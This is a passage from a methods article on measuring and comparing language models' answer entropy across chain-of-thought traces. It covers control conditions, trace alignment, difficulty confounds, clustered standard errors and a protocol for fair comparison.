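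The failure also changed the ranking of the models. Qwen3-8B scored 8.6 points below Qwen3-4B on MMLU-Pro, but on traces without a box it scored higher, at 71.6% against 70.6%. The boxed traces may come from different kinds of questions, so this comparison does not exactly correct for the failure. Rescaling the letter probabilities would have hidden the problem, because the model would have looked as certain as the others. Ballon and colleagues noticed it because accuracy dropped between the 90% mark and the end of the trace.

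### What the three controls rule out

Ballon and colleagues also replaced the trace with other text of the same length before forcing an answer. Each kind of replacement tests a different explanation for the rise in accuracy. The table shows the change in accuracy on MMLU-Pro, compared with no reasoning, for text as long as the full trace.

| Text before the forced answer | What it shares with the original | Change in accuracy (points) |
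|---|---|---|
| Original trace | | +18 to +33 |
| Random tokens | Length | −2 to +1 |
| Trace from another question | Length and style of reasoning | −18 to −6 |
| Original tokens, shuffled | Length and vocabulary | +5 to +11 |

The random tokens rule out length as the explanation. The trace from another question rules out the idea that fluent reasoning about any question would help. The shuffled tokens show that vocabulary accounts for some, but not most, of the gain. Some of the gain from the shuffled tokens may come from option letters, since a letter that appears often in the trace is still frequent after shuffling.

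A trace from another question did much less harm on GPQA Diamond than on MMLU-Pro, with changes between −6 and +3 points. The harm may be greater on MMLU-Pro because the trace sometimes includes an answer letter, which the model then repeats.

These controls concern accuracy, but they would be just as useful for entropy. A borrowed trace that ends by choosing C could push the entropy close to zero even if it contained no information about the question. If this happened in model Y but not in model X, Y's lower entropy on its own traces might be partly due to a greater tendency to copy stated conclusions.

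### Lining up traces of different lengths

To compare two models partway through their reasoning, we have to decide which positions in their traces correspond. Suppose both models settle on an answer after 1,500 tokens, but model X stops at 2,000 while model Y continues checking until 10,000. As a share of the trace, X settles at 75% and Y at 15%. If we compared them at the 20% mark, Y would look far more certain only because it wrote more after settling.

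Aligning traces by token count drops the short ones as the count rises, which leaves mostly harder questions. Aligning by percentage keeps every trace at every position, but it requires finished traces, and the same percentage covers very different amounts of text in different traces. Boppana and colleagues divided traces into hundredths and got less smooth curves for GPT-OSS-120B than for DeepSeek-R1, because GPT-OSS-120B's traces were shorter.

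Alignment by sentence or step, which Datta and colleagues used, follows the content more closely but depends on the model's style and the rule for splitting text. Cochran (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal*, repeated Zhao's experiment with four models and confirmed that answers are more often right when the entropy never rises. But only 15% of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's traces on MATH-500 had no rise in entropy, compared with 27% in Zhao's experiment. One difference between the studies is that Cochran split the traces at blank lines, while Zhao looked mainly for numbered steps. More steps give the entropy more chances to rise. If each step has a 10% chance of an apparent rise, 81% of traces with two steps will show none, but only 43% of traces with eight.

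Length limits can also create false differences between models. In Cochran's study, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had smooth curves on only about 1% of traces, far fewer than the three ordinary models. It also answered 23% of MATH-500 problems correctly, while Jiang and colleagues measured 92.8% for complete traces from the same model. Cochran stopped each trace at 600 tokens and each continuation at 150. The model writes long traces, so these measurements probably cover only the start of its reasoning.

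Even at matching positions, the same entropy can mean different things in different models. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, trained one base model in three ways and measured how peaked each version's next-token probabilities were. Before any reasoning, this measure's average AUROC for predicting whether the model would solve a problem was 0.64 after distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger one, but 0.32 after reinforcement learning. Later in the trace, confidence became informative in the reinforcement-learning version, but in the distilled version it could become higher on wrong traces than on right ones. These are next-token measurements along the trace, not forced answers, but they are a reason to compare models at several positions.

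### Different questions, different difficulty

Differences in entropy between tasks reflect both the model's certainty and the difficulty of the questions. In the prediction study, Qwen3-32B's mean entropy ranged from 0.03 to 0.45 nats across the four unfamiliar datasets, so changing the dataset can affect entropy more than changing the model.

The same problem can appear when two models answer the same benchmark. Suppose both have an entropy of 0.1 nats on easy questions and 0.8 on hard ones. If 30% of model X's readings come from easy questions and 70% from hard ones, its average is 0.59 nats. If the proportions are reversed for model Y, its average is 0.31. This can happen if a researcher cuts every trace after each sentence and X writes much longer traces on hard questions. Ballon and colleagues found that longer traces were less often correct in all five models, so this imbalance is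 likely in practice. Averaging within each question first, then across questions, removes the imbalance.

The same entropy may also be a better sign of correctness on one task than on another. In Cochran's study, the total fall in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's answer entropy had almost no correlation with correctness on GSM8K (−0.02) but a moderate one on MATH-500 (0.41).

If X is still less certain than Y on the same questions, the questions may be harder for X. That would be a real difference in certainty, but it would not show that X is more cautious. To test whether it is, the researcher could use separate traces to estimate how often each model solves each question, then compare the entropies on questions that both solve at about the same rate.

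It also helps to separate the trace from the model that answers. *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* (2026) suggests having one fixed model answer from different models' traces, which puts the traces on a common scale. We can extend this by having models X and Y each answer from both sets of traces. If both models have higher entropy on X's traces, X's text leaves the answer more open. If X has higher entropy on both sets, the difference comes from how X turns a text into an answer.

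### Why thousands of readings may come from only sixty questions

*The Shape of Overthinking* studied 6,000 traces from Qwen3-8B, 100 for each of 60 competition problems. Suppose we force one answer on each trace and the correlation between readings on the same problem is 0.3. By the formula in the previous section, the 6,000 readings are worth 6,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.3), or about 195 independent ones. Cutting each trace at ten points instead would give 60,000 readings, but if the correlation stayed the same, they would be worth only about 200. At this correlation, the effective number cannot exceed 60 / 0.3 = 200, however many readings we take on these problems.

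If the entropies have a standard deviation of 0.4 nats, treating the 6,000 readings as independent gives a standard error of 0.005 for the average. The correct figure is 0.029, more than five times as large. Evaluations of language models often wrongly assume independence. *evalci* (2026) notes that standard errors that account for repeated samples of a question can be more than three times the usual ones, and *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical standard errors are 40–60% too small.

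Ballon and colleagues' significance tests have a mild version of this problem. The tests pool three runs of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions into 594 pairs, but runs on the same question are not independent. This does not cast doubt on the gains of 18 to 31 points from reasoning, but some of the smaller effects of shuffled text are less certain than they appear.

Researchers can fix this by resampling whole questions, along with all their traces and cuts. They draw 60 questions at random with replacement, recompute the difference between the models, and repeat this at least a thousand times. The middle 95% of the results forms a 95% confidence interval. Cochran resampled problems this way, but warns that the interval does not measure how much the result would change if the models wrote new traces.

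Comparing the models question by question gives a more precise estimate of the difference between them, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends. Suppose each model's average entropy on a question has a standard deviation of 0.4 nats across questions, and the two models' averages correlate at 0.8. With 60 questions, the standard error of the difference is 0.073 nats if we ignore the pairing and 0.033 if we use it. A gap of 0.1 nats would then be about 1.4 standard errors from zero without pairing and three with it. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that, in controlled experiments, such methods can detect differences several times smaller.

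### A protocol for a fair comparison

This procedure is for two models on one multiple-choice task:

1. State the claim and choose the scale and the positions in the trace before measuring anything.
2. Give both models the same questions. Rotate the options so that each one appears at every letter, and generate new traces for each order.
3. Run both models at the same numerical precision, and read the probabilities before any sampling temperature applies.
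4. Find a suffix for each model that leads directly to a letter. The suffixes need not be identical, but repeat the measurement with a second one for each model.
5. Force an answer after each complete trace and compare it with the model's own answer. This check should reveal failures like Qwen3-8B's.
6. Take the same number of cuts from every trace. Align them once by percentage and once by tokens.
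7. Average within each question, take the difference between the models, and resample whole questions to get a confidence interval.
8. Fit a temperature for each model on separate labelled questions at the same positions, then repeat the comparison. If the difference disappears, it may be only a difference in sharpness.
9. Have each model answer from the other's traces, and from traces that belong to other questions.

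Two tasks have no questions in common, so a researcher cannot make a paired comparison between them. The researcher can instead divide each entropy by its maximum possible value and compare questions that the model solves equally often, but any remaining difference is only suggestive.

A report of the comparison should state:

- the exact version and numerical precision of each model
- the number of questions, traces per question and cuts per trace, and how many readings the researchers discarded
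- the number of options on each question and their order
- the suffix, the position of the closing tag and the tokens that counted as answers
- the outside mass for each model at each stage of the trace
- the temperature and, for sampled answers, the number of samples, the estimator and the grouping rule
- the rule for splitting and aligning traces, and any limit on their length
- the scale, and whether the average is over readings or questions
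- each model's accuracy, calibration and preference for letters
- the difference in nats, with a confidence interval from resampled questions
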